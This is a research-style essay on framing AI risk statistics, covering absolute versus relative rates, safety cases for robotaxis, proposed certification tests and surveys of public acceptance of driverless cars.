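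Leaving out the denominator has a more reliable effect. People see a risk as larger when a chart shows only the 4 people affected than when it shows all 100. Ancker and colleagues call the evidence for this strong, and Benda and colleagues found that such charts also make people more willing to act to reduce a risk. An AI company's cars would look dangerous in a chart of only their crashes and very safe in a chart of only the crashes they avoided. Both charts would leave out the hundreds of millions of miles in which nothing happened. Printing the denominator in bold red type doesn't seem to help, at least in the one credible experiment that tried it with a chart.

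### Seat belts, per trip and per lifetime

In the 1970s few American motorists wore seat belts, although most knew that belts worked. In *Accident Probabilities and Seat Belt Usage*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1978) suggested that people were thinking about one trip at a time. They estimated that about 1 trip in 3.5 million ended in a death and 1 in 100,000 in a disabling injury, so drivers almost always arrived without serious injury whether or not they wore a belt.

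In an earlier experiment, people playing a farm management game ignored small probabilities. Players could insure against five hazards for $500 each, and the expected loss from every hazard was $495. Seventy-three percent of players insured against a 25% chance of losing $1,980, but only 33% insured against a 0.2% chance of losing $247,500, which would have meant losing the farm.

Slovic and colleagues then tried a longer period. At 800 trips a year for fifty years, an American would make 40,000 trips, enough for the tiny risk of each one to add up. They recruited 79 people, most of them students, through an advertisement in the University of Oregon newspaper and randomly gave each person either the single-trip or the lifetime figures.

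| | Single-trip figures | Lifetime figures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of a fatal accident | 1 in 3.5 million | about 1% |
| Chance of a disabling injury | 1 in 100,000 | about 33% |
| Expected the information to change their seat belt use | 10% | 39% |
| Favoured a law requiring seat belts or air bags | 54% | 78% |

The difference between the groups can't be attributed to the denominator alone. Slovic and colleagues also told the single-trip group that seat belts were "just not necessary" because the risk was so small, and told the lifetime group that belts were "quite important" because it was so high. The experiment can't separate the effect of these arguments from the effect of the figures. It also measured what people said they would do, and Slovic and colleagues warned that the new attitudes might fade after many more safe trips.

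Later research has done little to settle the matter. Ancker and colleagues found only one credible experiment on how the time period affects the perceived size of a risk. Its participants judged a lifetime risk of disease to be much higher than a ten-year risk, but the lifetime risk really was higher. The seat belt figures have the same problem, because someone who makes 40,000 trips does face more danger than someone who makes one. A longer period changes both the actual risk and the way the hazard is presented, and either could make people worry more.

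### Small risks to many people

The seat belt example also shows a weakness in absolute rates. A 1 in 3.5 million risk of death per trip seems small enough to ignore, and for one trip it probably is. But Americans were making about 163 billion trips a year, so the same rate implied roughly 47,000 annual deaths. Motorists were considering a single trip while safety officials were considering the whole population, and both were partly right. Slovic and colleagues thought this difference explained much of the frustration between them.

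AI systems can very quickly reach a scale at which even rare failures happen often. If a chatbot gives one dangerous answer in every 10 million requests, hardly any user will ever see one, but at a billion requests a day it will give 100 of them daily. A developer that publishes only the rate could make the danger look negligible without stating anything false.

Absolute rates can make benefits look negligible too. In an example from Skubisz and colleagues, breast screening reduces deaths over ten years from 4 in 1,000 women to 3 in 1,000. Health organisations usually advertise this as a 25% reduction. The absolute reduction of 0.1 percentage points looks much less impressive, and a woman might reasonably decide that screening isn't worth the trouble. But for a health service that screens a million women, the same reduction means 1,000 fewer deaths.

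The usual reply is to show both absolute and relative risk. Skubisz and colleagues recommend giving readers enough information to work out both, and use anthrax as an example. An American's chance of catching it is about 1 in 300 million in a typical year, and was about 23 in 300 million in 2001, when someone deliberately released the spores. Because the denominator stays the same, readers can see that the risk rose 23-fold and that it remained tiny. The denominator is also close to the US population, so the numerators are roughly the number of cases nationwide.

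An AI company could report the chance of failure per use, the number of uses per year, and the expected number of failures per year. The yearly total would show how much harm can result even when the rate is low, and the rate would let readers compare years in which use differed.

Showing both scales gives passengers and officials the figure each needs, but they may not weigh the two equally. In the seat belt experiment, participants eventually saw both sets of figures with both arguments, and 80% found the lifetime case more convincing. Whoever writes the summary still decides which number goes in the headline, and giving both mainly makes that decision easier to challenge.

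### The missing regulators

Hardly any of this research shows how regulators interpret risk. None of the 35 studies in Cochrane's review involved policy makers, even though the reviewers set out to include them, and none measured what people actually did. Making Numbers Meaningful excluded studies of professional audiences. Nearly all the evidence also comes from health, although a few experiments have tested ways of describing the safety of automated vehicles.

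Studies of other professionals offer some indirect evidence. Skubisz and colleagues cite research from 1995 in which grant agencies were more likely to fund work on a treatment if they had read about its benefits in relative terms. They also describe an experiment in which German legal professionals, most of them soon to qualify as judges, had to work out what a DNA match implied about a defendant. When given probabilities, 13% answered correctly, compared with 68% when given natural frequencies. In *Natural frequencies facilitate diagnostic inferences of managers*, natural frequencies raised managers' share of correct answers from 19.7% to 38.8%.

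Cochrane found no overall difference between health professionals and consumers, so expertise may not protect officials from being swayed by relative figures. But in most of these experiments, one person read a short text and answered immediately. A regulator usually has colleagues and several weeks, and can ask the company for the counts behind its percentages.

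## The case for safety arguments and agreed limits

Relative and absolute figures are both averages over everything a system does. In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, the engineer Philip Koopman argues that no average can show whether a robotaxi is safe enough. In his deliberately extreme example, every car in the US becomes autonomous tomorrow and yearly road deaths fall by 75%, from about 40,000 to 10,000. But all 10,000 victims are children on marked crossings in school zones, hit by cars speeding through red lights. Koopman expects that the public would care far more about the children than about the 30,000 lives saved.

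Koopman calls such a pattern a risk hot spot, a set of incidents that share a victim group or a type of mistake. A milder example is the shift Goodall described, in which fewer car occupants die but more pedestrians do.

Waymo's record so far shows no shift of risk onto pedestrians. The company reports a larger reduction in crashes that injure pedestrians than in injury crashes overall. Only a separate count for pedestrians can establish this, because the overall rate could fall even if more pedestrians were injured.

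A company's cars can also have a good average crash rate despite a fault that the company could correct. Waymo's cars repeatedly drove past stopped school buses in Austin, which doesn't raise the crash rate unless a car hits someone. In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, Koopman criticises the company for continuing to operate after the school district had begged it to stop.

Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, describe a driving system whose maker programmed it to roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 mph, which led to a US recall. Even if a study showed that rolling stops made the roads safer overall by preventing rear-end collisions, they think people would probably still see an unreasonable risk in a car programmed to break the law.

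### Robotaxis in the way of ambulances

In July 2026, NHTSA (2026) wrote to developers of driverless vehicles about a failure that mostly does not show up in average crash rates. Their vehicles had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, and failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke and traffic cones. The agency's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, called this a "functional insufficiency" and rejected the idea that emergency scenes are rare "edge cases".

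ISO 21448, an international standard on vehicle safety, uses the term "functional insufficiency" for a gap in a car's specification, or a limitation of its sensors or software, that can make the car behave dangerously even though nothing has broken. A robotaxi that stops in front of a fire engine because its software can't determine what to do may be working exactly as its designers intended, so fixing the problem means changing the design.

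NHTSA's letter gave no counts or rates. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that federal regulators had counted at least six incidents in which first responders had to take control of a Waymo during an emergency. According to Koopman and Widen, the San Francisco fire department had reported 74 cases of robotaxi interference by August 2023, although nobody had definitively shown that any of them harmed a person. These numbers are small for fleets that drive millions of miles, but Morrison still called the pattern unacceptable because delays can be fatal.

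Defenders of crash rates can reasonably reply that a car that stops in the wrong place is dangerous partly because other vehicles may hit it, and that the data already include those crashes. Of the 78 serious Waymo crashes that Understanding AI examined, 12 involved another vehicle hitting a stopped Waymo from the front or side, and many of the rear-end collisions also involved stopped cars. Waymo also had to report the freeway crash near the Golden Gate Bridge to federal regulators, although nothing touched its stopped car.

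However, all of these counts start with a crash. If a robotaxi holds up an ambulance for three minutes and the patient dies, the death doesn't appear in any crash rate. Crash rates also leave out the time police officers spend moving a stuck car when they should be dealing with the emergency.

An average rate also doesn't show whether failures happen together. If 1,000 cars each stall once, at different times of the year, each stall is a small nuisance. If they all stall in the hour after an earthquake, they could block ambulances across a city, yet the yearly rate would be the same. In April 2026, the robotaxi service Apollo Go appeared to shut down in Wuhan, and its cars stopped all over the city, including on freeways. Understanding AI reports that several crashes seemed to result.

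Human drivers obstruct ambulances too. A reader who commented on Koopman's *Robotaxi Scaling Is Just Beginning* objected that Koopman counts every robotaxi mishap but treats the human drivers they replace as neutral. The criticism is fair, and it also applies to NHTSA's letter, which gives no figures for human drivers and so can't show that robotaxis are worse. Better counts would settle whether they are, but a city would still have to decide how many delayed ambulances it should accept in return for one fewer serious crash.

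### Separate limits for separate harms

Koopman's alternative draws on Herbert Simon's proposal that decision-makers should often look for an option that is good enough in every respect rather than the one that scores highest on a single measure. For robotaxis, this means setting a limit for each kind of harm and requiring the fleet to stay within all of them, so a very low crash rate could not make up for running red lights.

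Koopman still wants robotaxis to do no more harm on average than comparable human-driven vehicles. They should also follow the rules of the road unless there is a good reason not to, avoid adding substantial risk for any identifiable group, and never do anything for which a human driver would lose their licence. Another proposed limit covers the whole transport system, so a fleet could fail it by drawing people away from safer trains. None of these limits requires perfection, and Koopman sees no reason to delay a fleet that meets them all.

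Some limits don't require crash statistics. *Green Lights and Red Flags* (Fischer, 2026) describes a bill that a member of Congress introduced after NHTSA's letter, which set no performance standard. Under the bill, officials could order robotaxis to avoid an area for up to 72 hours during an emergency, and companies would have two minutes to comply. A fire chief could check whether the cars had left in time without knowing how many miles the fleet had driven.

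The drawback is that failing any one limit can keep a fleet off the roads even if it would prevent hundreds of deaths. Those deaths are the kind of loss that RAND tried to estimate. Koopman accepts that meeting the other limits might mean saving somewhat fewer lives at first. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the limit. The case for holding back a fleet is much stronger if it endangers schoolchildren than if it sometimes takes up residents' parking spaces.

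### How a safety case works

A safety case connects agreed limits to the evidence that a system meets them. UL 4600, a US safety standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case that covers the system's whole life (McGeorge and Glomsrud, 2025, *A modular risk concept for complex systems*).

The developer begins with a top-level claim, which in the car industry is usually the "absence of unreasonable risk". ISO 26262, another vehicle safety standard, defines an unreasonable risk as one that is unacceptable in its context under "valid societal moral concepts". The top-level claim is therefore partly a moral judgement, so engineers can't establish it by testing alone.

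The next step is an argument that breaks the top claim into smaller ones. Suppose a robotaxi company claims that its cars don't obstruct emergency crews. Yoshida and Koopman's *Five Rules of the Road for Automated Vehicle Success* argues that, to handle unfamiliar situations safely, a car must recognise that it needs help before it gets into trouble, and the people helping it must have the skill and authority to get it out. The company could therefore argue that its cars recognise when they are unsure, that they then stop out of the way, and that its remote staff can move a stuck car within a minute.

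Each of these smaller claims needs evidence. The company might provide results from test-track trials with real fire engines, records of emergency scenes its cars have encountered on the road, and timings from drills with its remote staff.

A reviewer then challenges the case by looking for ways the claim could be false even if the evidence is accurate. The trials may have used cones and flares but no barrier tape. Koopman and Widen describe a robotaxi incident that involved dragging emergency tape and downed power lines along a street. The drills may have assumed that the phone network would work. In San Francisco, a group of robotaxis became stranded and blocked a street when a concert elsewhere reportedly overloaded the network. If the challenge succeeds, the company has to gather more evidence, change the system or make a narrower claim, for example by keeping its cars away from large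 events.

An average such as a crash rate can show a regulator that something is wrong. A well-made safety case is more useful in one respect, because it also shows which assumptions the company relied on, so a reviewer can find a weak one before anyone gets hurt.

The same method works for AI models outside driving. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes the arguments that safety cases for advanced models typically use. A developer can argue that the model lacks a dangerous ability, that safeguards would prevent harm even if it had the ability, or that the model is unlikely to attempt anything harmful.

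### Persuasive but wrong

The obvious objection is that a company can write a convincing safety case for a system that isn't safe. Koopman and Widen point out that UL 4600 lets whoever writes the safety case define "safe", so a company has some freedom to choose a claim that it can support. The standard requires an argument that is "compelling, comprehensible, and valid", and Koopman and Widen would replace "valid" with "sound". An argument is valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, but it is sound only if the premises are also true. An argument that remote staff can free any stuck car could be valid and convincing but still unsound if it assumes that the phone network never fails.

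Waymo relies on a safety case before it puts cars on the road, yet it still needed a recall in June 2026 over freeway construction zones. *Quick Look At Redefining Safety* (Koopman, 2025) sums up "absence of unreasonable risk", the industry's usual top claim, as "not dangerous enough to be recalled". By that definition, the recall contradicted the claim.

A safety case's top claim can also be true but too weak. Koopman imagines a city in which every car drives like an average 18-year-old. Investigators might find no specific defect to recall, but the roads could become more dangerous because most of today's drivers are older and safer. A safety case therefore needs an independent check from crash data, which can reveal problems its writers never thought of. It also needs a critic who doesn't work for them. Whether regulators get to see the case at all is a separate problem.

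### A failure rate set in advance

One way to limit the author's freedom is to have somebody else set the standard. In aviation, a safety-critical function such as flight control may fail no more than once in a billion hours of operation. A single aircraft would have to fly non-stop for about 114,000 years to reach a billion hours. But 10,000 aircraft constantly in the air would reach it in about 11 years, so even this limit allows an occasional failure somewhere in the world.

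To argue that a function meets its billion-hour safety target, aircraft makers analyse how its parts could fail and follow strict rules for writing and checking its software. They don't test it for a billion hours. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) reports that no commercial aircraft has crashed because of a failure in software certified under DO-178, aviation's software standard. But following the rules for writing software could not make up for a dangerous specification in the Boeing 737 MAX, whose two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people even though the software involved did what its specification required.

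Engineers can't inspect a neural network line by line as they would ordinary software. Levy and Perl therefore proposed a two-stage statistical test in April 2026. First, a public authority sets the highest acceptable failure rate, δ, and the range of conditions in which the system has to meet it. Levy and Perl compare this to setting a speed limit, which also means accepting some crashes. The developer then has to show that the system's failure rate, including a margin for sampling error, is no higher than δ.

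Levy and Perl illustrate the test with an emergency braking system that has to recognise pedestrians:

1. The developer takes pictures of pedestrians that the system classifies correctly, and makes many altered copies of each, with added glare, lens scratches or sensor noise.
2. For each copy, the developer records how much confidence the system has in its most likely wrong answer.
3. If these scores follow a bell curve, or can be transformed so that they do, the curve gives the probability of a wrong answer for that picture.
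4. The developer averages the probabilities over all the pictures and adds the margin for sampling error. The system passes if the result is no higher than δ.

The choice of δ determines whether this is practical. Levy and Perl use aviation's one in a billion as their example and calculate the margin with Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average is likely to be from the true average. The developer needs about ln(100) ÷ 2*t*² pictures for a margin of *t* with 99% confidence. For a margin of 1 in 1,000, that is 2.3 million pictures. For one in a billion, it is 2.3 billion billion, which would take 73 years at a billion pictures per second. Less cautious methods need far fewer, but the example shows that an authority could easily set a limit that nobody can prove they meet by this method.

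The denominators also differ, because aviation's limit is per hour and this test measures the chance of an error per altered picture. A regulator would have to decide how many pictures make up an hour of driving, and how many the system can misread before that counts as a failure.

Levy and Perl also acknowledge that the certificate doesn't cover deliberate attacks or conditions outside the chosen range, and that if the authority chooses the range badly, a system could pass without being safe on the road. When researchers tested language models on text with random typing errors, the scores often didn't follow a bell curve, so the method's formal guarantee didn't hold in those cases. The braking example demonstrates the procedure, but Levy and Perl have not yet certified a deployed system.

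Koopman's criticism of averages would also apply to a single δ. A system could recognise pedestrians well overall but often miss construction workers in yellow clothing, if its training data included too few of them. But the test works on one category at a time, so an authority could set separate limits for different groups. The most valuable part of the proposal is probably that the authority sets the limits first, so a developer can't choose a convenient definition of "acceptable" after seeing the results.

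### Who decides what is acceptable?

Current rules mostly leave that decision to the developer. As van Lier and colleagues summarise it, Article 9(5) of the EU's AI Act requires residual risk to be acceptable both for each hazard and for the system as a whole. This partly answers Koopman's objection, because a system with one unacceptable hazard fails the requirement even if its overall risk is low. But the Act doesn't define "acceptable", and legal scholars cited by Levy and Perl say that providers largely certify themselves.

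The article applies only to systems that the Act classifies as high-risk, including some used in employment, policing and the courts. General-purpose AI models have separate obligations. The Act originally set August 2026 as the starting date for most high-risk systems, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying this to as late as December 2027.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) deliberately sets no level of tolerable risk in its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework. It leaves the choice to organisations, communities, regulators and sector norms. That makes sense for a document meant to cover both film recommendations and medical diagnosis, but it also means a company can follow the framework without anyone outside the company agreeing to the risk it has chosen to tolerate.

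AI developers have said little about how much risk they would tolerate. Stelling and colleagues assessed the policies in which 12 companies explain how they manage catastrophic risks, and every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance. The policies often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable criteria. Several companies judged their risk relative to competitors' risk, which would allow the whole industry to lower its standards together. California can fine large developers up to $1 million for each violation of their own policies, but it is hard to prove that a company exceeded a risk limit if its policy does not define one.

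These scores measure what the companies wrote, and their practice may be better or worse. Stelling and colleagues scored the policies against a framework that one of them had helped design, based on practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A company might reasonably reply that nobody yet knows how to calculate the probability of an AI-assisted biological attack, but it could still state the highest probability it would accept, and outsiders could then debate that number.

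Asking the public would not fully solve the problem. Van Lier and colleagues distinguish between social acceptance, meaning that people put up with a technology, and ethical acceptability, meaning that imposing its risks on them is justified. People may accept a technology only because they know little about its risks or have no realistic alternative. Whether the risk is justified also depends on who bears it, who had the power to agree to it, and whether those it harms can get compensation or protection.

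This distinction also weakens part of Koopman's argument, which often appeals to what the public would tolerate. Neither public outrage at a robotaxi crash nor high demand for robotaxi rides proves whether the risk was justified. Koopman's fairness argument is better. A pedestrian who is put in more danger to make passengers safer has grounds to complain, even if total deaths fall and most voters approve.

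## Does framing change whether people accept an AI system?

People may accept or refuse an AI system whether or not they understand its risks. Acceptance still matters, because passengers who won't ride in driverless cars and residents who object to them can keep them off the streets even if they are safe. Most experiments on acceptance are about driverless cars, and probably few of the participants had ridden in one.

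### Where "four to five times as safe" comes from

Liu, Yang and Xu (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?*, surveyed 499 people in China and concluded that self-driving cars should be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones. The researchers derived this figure by comparing two separate groups, one that rated the risks of human driving and one that rated the risks of a future in which cars drive themselves. Each person saw a series of death rates, from 1 in 1,000 people a year to 1 in 10 million, and marked each rate as "never accept", "hard to accept", "easy to accept" or "fully accept". The researchers counted the last two answers as acceptance.

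The researchers then fitted the share of people accepting a risk to the logarithm of the death rate, so that acceptance falls by the same number of percentage points each time the death rate rises tenfold. The curve for self-driving cars lay below the one for human drivers. The researchers compared the death rates at which each group reached a given level of acceptance. Half of the respondents accepted 2.1 deaths per million people a year from human driving but only 0.5 from self-driving cars, a ratio of 4.2. The average ratio over acceptance levels from 30% to 80% was 4.7. *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, by Liu, Wang and Vincent, gives these details and reports a repeat of the survey with 549 people in South Korea, where the average ratio was 5.5.

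A little algebra shows how much this result depends on the method. If the two curves are parallel, the ratio is

10^(*d* ÷ *b*)

where *d* is the gap in acceptance between the two kinds of car at the same death rate, and *b* is the drop in acceptance for each tenfold rise in deaths. Suppose that self-driving cars are 10 points less acceptable and that acceptance drops 15 points per tenfold rise. The ratio is then about 4.6. If acceptance drops 30 points instead, the same 10-point gap gives a ratio of only 2.2. So a large ratio can mean that people are much more hostile to machines, or just that they hardly distinguish between one tiny death rate and another.

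The ratio also varied with the kind of harm. For injuries it was 2.4 in China and 4.0 in South Korea, and for property damage it was 3.5 in both countries. The Chinese survey also stated the risks per kilometre driven, and the results were similar.

The absolute figures are harder to take literally. China's actual death rate from traffic was about 188 per million people a year, roughly 90 times what half the respondents would accept from human drivers. Respondents had read statistics on road deaths before answering, yet enforcing their limits would mean banning human driving too. The ratio between their limits for human drivers and for machines could still be right, but only if whatever made them so strict about human drivers lowered their limits for machines by the same factor.

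The press reported little of this. Claims Journal stated in the headline of *Survey* (2018) that self-driving cars had to cut deaths by at least 75% "to stay on the roads", although the survey measured ratings of hypothetical risks. Four to five times as safe does mean 75% to 80% fewer deaths. If the same standard applied to crashes, Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes would meet it, but the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's figure of 68% for police-reportable crashes would not.

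### Equal safety without equal acceptance

Liu, Wang and Vincent also tested whether people judge a machine and a human differently when told they are equally safe. They asked 292 Chinese students to imagine taking a taxi with "the average safety performance of all human drivers". For some the driver was a person, and for others the car drove itself. On a scale from 1 to 10, students given the human driver rated the risk as more acceptable (5.4 compared with 4.7), trusted the driving more (6.4 compared with 5.4) and reported much less fear and dread (4.0 compared with 6.3).

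The researchers used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect runs through some third factor, to test whether trust or fear explained the gap in acceptance. Trust accounted for about 0.5 of the 0.7 points, and fear had no clear effect. A repeat with 273 South Korean students gave the same pattern, with trust accounting for about 0.2 of a 0.6-point gap. Those students also said how willing they would be to ride in the car, and for this question fear mattered more than trust. People may tolerate a risk in principle but still be too afraid to take it themselves.

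These numbers don't fully support the claim that lower trust explains the gap. In both countries, the part of the gap that trust and fear didn't explain was as large as the trust effect, although it was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The researchers also measured trust and acceptance in the same questionnaire and didn't change trust experimentally, so a general dislike of driverless taxis could have lowered both. The trust question was about the car's "driving performance", which the text had just described as average, so a low answer might only mean that people didn't believe the text.

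In the last of the four studies, 120 South Koreans read about a self-driving taxi five times as safe as the average driver. They accepted its risk as readily as the earlier group had accepted the human driver's (4.6 in both cases), but they feared it more. Liu, Wang and Vincent take this to confirm the four-to-five figure. However, they did not test a taxi that was twice or three times as safe, which people might have accepted just as readily.

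### A smaller number from the Netherlands

Asking people to choose between policies gives a lower estimate. For *Death by automation* (2020), Huang, van Cranenburgh and Chorus surveyed 412 people recruited near car parks in The Hague and Delft. Each person chose repeatedly among three transport policies for 2045, which differed in travel time and in the number of deaths each year from conventional cars, technical failures of automated cars, and deliberate misuse such as hacking. The researchers used these choices to calculate how heavily people weighed each kind of death.

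A death from a technical failure in an automated car counted as much as 1.5 deaths from conventional cars, and a death from misuse counted as much as 2.2. At those weights, automated cars would need to cause 35% fewer deaths to offset the extra dislike if all the deaths came from technical failures, or 55% fewer if all came from misuse. An earlier Dutch choice study by Overakker found weights of about 4 and 5.5, so even similar methods can produce weights that differ by a factor of more than two.

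Huang and colleagues also ran a framing experiment. Those figures came from people who had first read about the situation at the time, when conventional cars caused 600 deaths a year and automated cars caused none. A second group faced the same choices after reading an expert's forecast that automated cars would cause some deaths and conventional cars fewer than 600. Their weight on technical failures fell to 1.1, which was statistically indistinguishable from equal treatment, and their weight on misuse fell to 1.7.

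The apparent aversion to machines may therefore come partly from starting at zero deaths, which makes the first few stand out. Huang and colleagues suggest that people will weigh these deaths less heavily as more of them occur. They are extrapolating a long way from a forecast on a questionnaire to real crashes with named victims, and 41% of the second group said they had not considered the forecast.

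### Everyone is a better driver than average

In *How safe is safe enough?*, Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) examined why people set such high demands. In their first study, 1,745 Americans used a slider to set how much safer than the average human a driver would have to be before they would accept a ride. Half answered about a self-driving car and half about a human driver for a ride-hailing company. Only 11% would ride in a self-driving car that was 10% safer than average, the standard RAND used for the early launch of self-driving cars in its model.

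Most respondents thought highly of their own driving, and the median respondent believed that 66% of crashes would disappear if everyone drove as they did. By comparison, Goodall's sober, attentive "model" drivers crashed only about a third less than average. People who thought they drove more safely than a given standard were much less likely to ride in a self-driving car that met it, which would be sensible if they were right about their own driving.

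Shariff and colleagues suspected that many respondents had misread the scale and treated "66% of crashes eliminated" as "safer than 66% of drivers", so in their second study they asked 896 people for percentiles instead. The median respondent claimed to be safer than 76% of American drivers. But the new question's worked example said that a "50% safer" car would halve the risk of death, while respondents answered by giving the share of drivers the car had to beat. A car that beats 50% of drivers is only as safe as the median driver. Both studies support the claim that people demand more of machines than of human drivers, but neither gives a reliable figure for how much more.

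The third study tested whether overconfidence causes people to hold self-driving cars to a higher standard than human drivers. Of 1,925 people recruited online, half first read that most people overrate their own abilities, including their driving. This lowered their average self-rating from the 73rd percentile to the 61st. They then demanded less of human drivers, but not measurably less of self-driving cars. So overconfidence may raise people's standards in general, but it doesn't seem to explain why they set higher standards for machines.

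British answers look very different. Suraci, in *Safety drives public support of automated vehicles*, reports a survey of 1,000 people by the research company DG Cities in December 2024. It described automated vehicles in words, relative to a "competent and careful" human driver:

| Described safety | Willing to use it |
| --- | --- |
| Slightly less safe | 3.7% |
| As safe | 36.8% |
| Slightly safer | 56.5% |
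| Much safer | about 75% |

In one DG Cities survey, more than half of respondents would use a vehicle "slightly safer" than a careful driver, whereas only 11% of Americans would ride in one 10% safer than an average driver, even though an average driver is a lower standard. The surveys differ in country and year as well as wording, so framing alone can't explain the gap. But 10% looks like a very poor score on a slider from 0% to 100%, while "slightly safer" sounds like a modest improvement. In a second DG Cities survey, in February 2025, support for introducing automated vehicles nearly doubled when people were told the vehicles would cut deaths and serious injuries by 10% rather than leave them unchanged.

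### Crash stories and disclaimers

The wording of a news story seems to matter less. Wong (2019), in *Who Has The Right of Way, Autonomous Vehicles or Drivers?*, gave 600 drivers from the UK and Hong Kong one of two invented reports of an autonomous vehicle killing a pedestrian. One focused on the victim, while the other described the vehicle's sensors and mapping, gave figures for how much such vehicles had reduced crashes and deaths, and mentioned that this was only the second crash of the year.

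Readers of the victim's story rated autonomous vehicles 2.72 out of 5 for safety, compared with 2.90 among readers of the statistics. The difference was about a quarter of a standard deviation, and the choice of story accounted for 1% of the variation in ratings. Both averages were below the midpoint. The stories also contained different facts, so even this small effect might come from the information rather than the tone. Wong did not test a version in which a human driver killed the pedestrian, so the study cannot show whether readers judge machines more harshly than people.

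Warnings about chatbots may be just as weak. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) tested disclaimers attached to advice and collected 378 ratings. Average trust was 3.9 out of 5, and people generally found the advice credible whichever disclaimer they saw.

### When errors cost money

Recent experiments have varied error rates directly. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 American adults an AI tool attempting ten diagrams. The tool failed on one, three or five of them, depending on the participant's group. Participants then bid for the chance to use it on new tasks, where a successful diagram earned them 50 cents. A random draw set the price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid it and used the tool, so participants did best by bidding exactly what the chance was worth to them.

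| Observed failure rate | Average bid | 50 cents × observed success rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 27 cents | 45 cents |
| 30% | 24 cents | 35 cents |
| 50% | 21 cents | 25 cents |

More errors reduced use, but not by much. Participants cut their bids by about 6 cents between the first row and the last. Someone who took the observed failure rate as their own chance of failure, and didn't mind the risk or the effort, would have cut theirs by 20 cents. Participants undervalued the good tool much more than the bad one. This may be reasonable, since ten examples are weak evidence about a tool and participants had to write their own instructions for it.

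The tool failed on either the simplest diagrams or the most complex. Anthis and colleagues had expected failures on simple tasks to put people off more, but the bids were 23 and 25 cents, too close to show a real difference. On a questionnaire, however, the simple failures lowered people's expectations of AI more, so a survey alone would have suggested an effect that did not appear in the bids.

*How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) found that the kind of failure affects how people rate an AI. Participants marked an AI down even when it missed someone who was hard to see, but were more forgiving when it missed people only very briefly. Two detectors with the same miss rate could therefore get different ratings.

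In medicine, the error rate can matter more than whether a human or an AI makes the decision. In *The acceptability to patients with macular disease to have retreatment decisions*, patients with an eye disease ranked ways of deciding on further treatment. These differed in error rate, speed, whether a human or an AI decided, and whether anyone checked the result. Patients cared most about the error rate and the check. Whether a human or an AI made the decision mattered little to them, and whether a human or an AI checked it made almost no difference. Yet several of them commented that AI should not be used at all.

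Doctors can be stricter. In *Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology*, a survey of Australian dermatologists, 30.3% said a diagnostic AI would have to match the error rate of the best dermatologist. Most dermatologists don't meet that standard themselves, but a doctor might reasonably want a second opinion to be better than their own before relying on it.

### Misunderstanding, distrust or preference?

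Someone might turn down an AI system that is as safe as a person because they misunderstand the numbers, because they don't believe whoever supplied them, or because they understand and believe them but care about something else, such as who is in control and who takes the blame. A clearer chart would help with the first problem and an independent audit with the second, but neither would probably change the minds of people who object for the third reason.

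Misunderstanding is common. In the December 2024 survey that Suraci describes, people guessed on average that about 11,400 people had been killed or seriously injured on British roads in 2023, when the official figure was 29,711. To someone who believes the lower number, a 10% reduction means about 1,140 people spared instead of 2,970. But misunderstanding can't easily explain why people treat machines and humans differently. Both groups in the Chinese and South Korean surveys read the same death rates, so confusion about tiny numbers should have affected them equally.

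There is better evidence that distrust of the source affects acceptance. The Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026) describes workshops in Leicester, Stirling and rural Norfolk, where DG Cities and its partners explained automated vehicles to members of the public and let them question experts. Participants openly distrusted information directly from manufacturers. They most trusted independent certification and real-world safety results, and they wanted the data to be public even though they might not read all of it. They also tended to think about safety in terms of behaviour, such as anticipating hazards, and knew little about collision rates. A company that publishes more precise crash rates may therefore not address these people's concerns.

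The Dutch respondents gave a death from hacking more weight than a death from a software fault. They may have been angry at a deliberate act, or sensibly worried that hackers might attack thousands of cars at once. Shariff and colleagues point to earlier work on betrayal aversion, a particular dislike of being harmed by something meant to protect you. In one experiment, people chose a vaccine that failed 2% of the time over one that failed 1% of the time but had a 0.01% chance of causing harm itself. If people react to robotaxis in the same way, advertising them mainly on safety could backfire, because each crash would then look like a broken promise.

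The evidence on blame is mixed. Liu, Wang and Vincent cite research in which people judged crashes involving self-driving cars more severely than equivalent crashes involving ordinary cars. They also cite a study by Awad and colleagues, *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, which, judging by its title, found the opposite tendency when a driver and an automated car share control.

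An experiment could separate the three explanations by giving people the same crash rate for a human driver and a machine. It would randomly vary how the rate is stated, who vouches for it, and who has control and pays for any harm. Participants would also have to restate the rate and say what rate they actually expect.

| Explanation | Result that would support it |
| --- | --- |
| Misunderstanding | The gap between human and machine closes among people who can restate the rate correctly |
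| Distrust | The gap closes when an independent body vouches for the rate, or among people who expect equal rates |
| Considered preference | The gap remains among people who understand and believe the rate, but changes with control or liability |

A better chart might make people more willing to ride with both human and machine drivers, so the useful measure is the gap between the two. None of the driving experiments above combined these tests. The study of eye patients comes closest to ruling out a strong preference for humans, at least where someone checks the decision, but a patient waiting for a scan result may feel differently from a passenger on a motorway.

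### What people say and what they ride

In August 2025, YouGov polled 1,002 American adults about driverless taxis and found that 74% had little or no trust in them and 53% would not feel comfortable in one under any circumstances. If cost and convenience were equal, 78% would choose a human driver and 9% a driverless taxi.

Meanwhile, Waymo's paid robotaxi rides grew tenfold, from 50,000 a week in May 2024 to half a million a week in March 2026 (Oh, *Waymo's now serving more than 500,000 paid robotaxi rides every week*). This growth is compatible with people meaning what they tell pollsters. Nine percent of American adults is about 24 million people, and if each of them took one robotaxi ride a year, that would come to about 460,000 rides a week.

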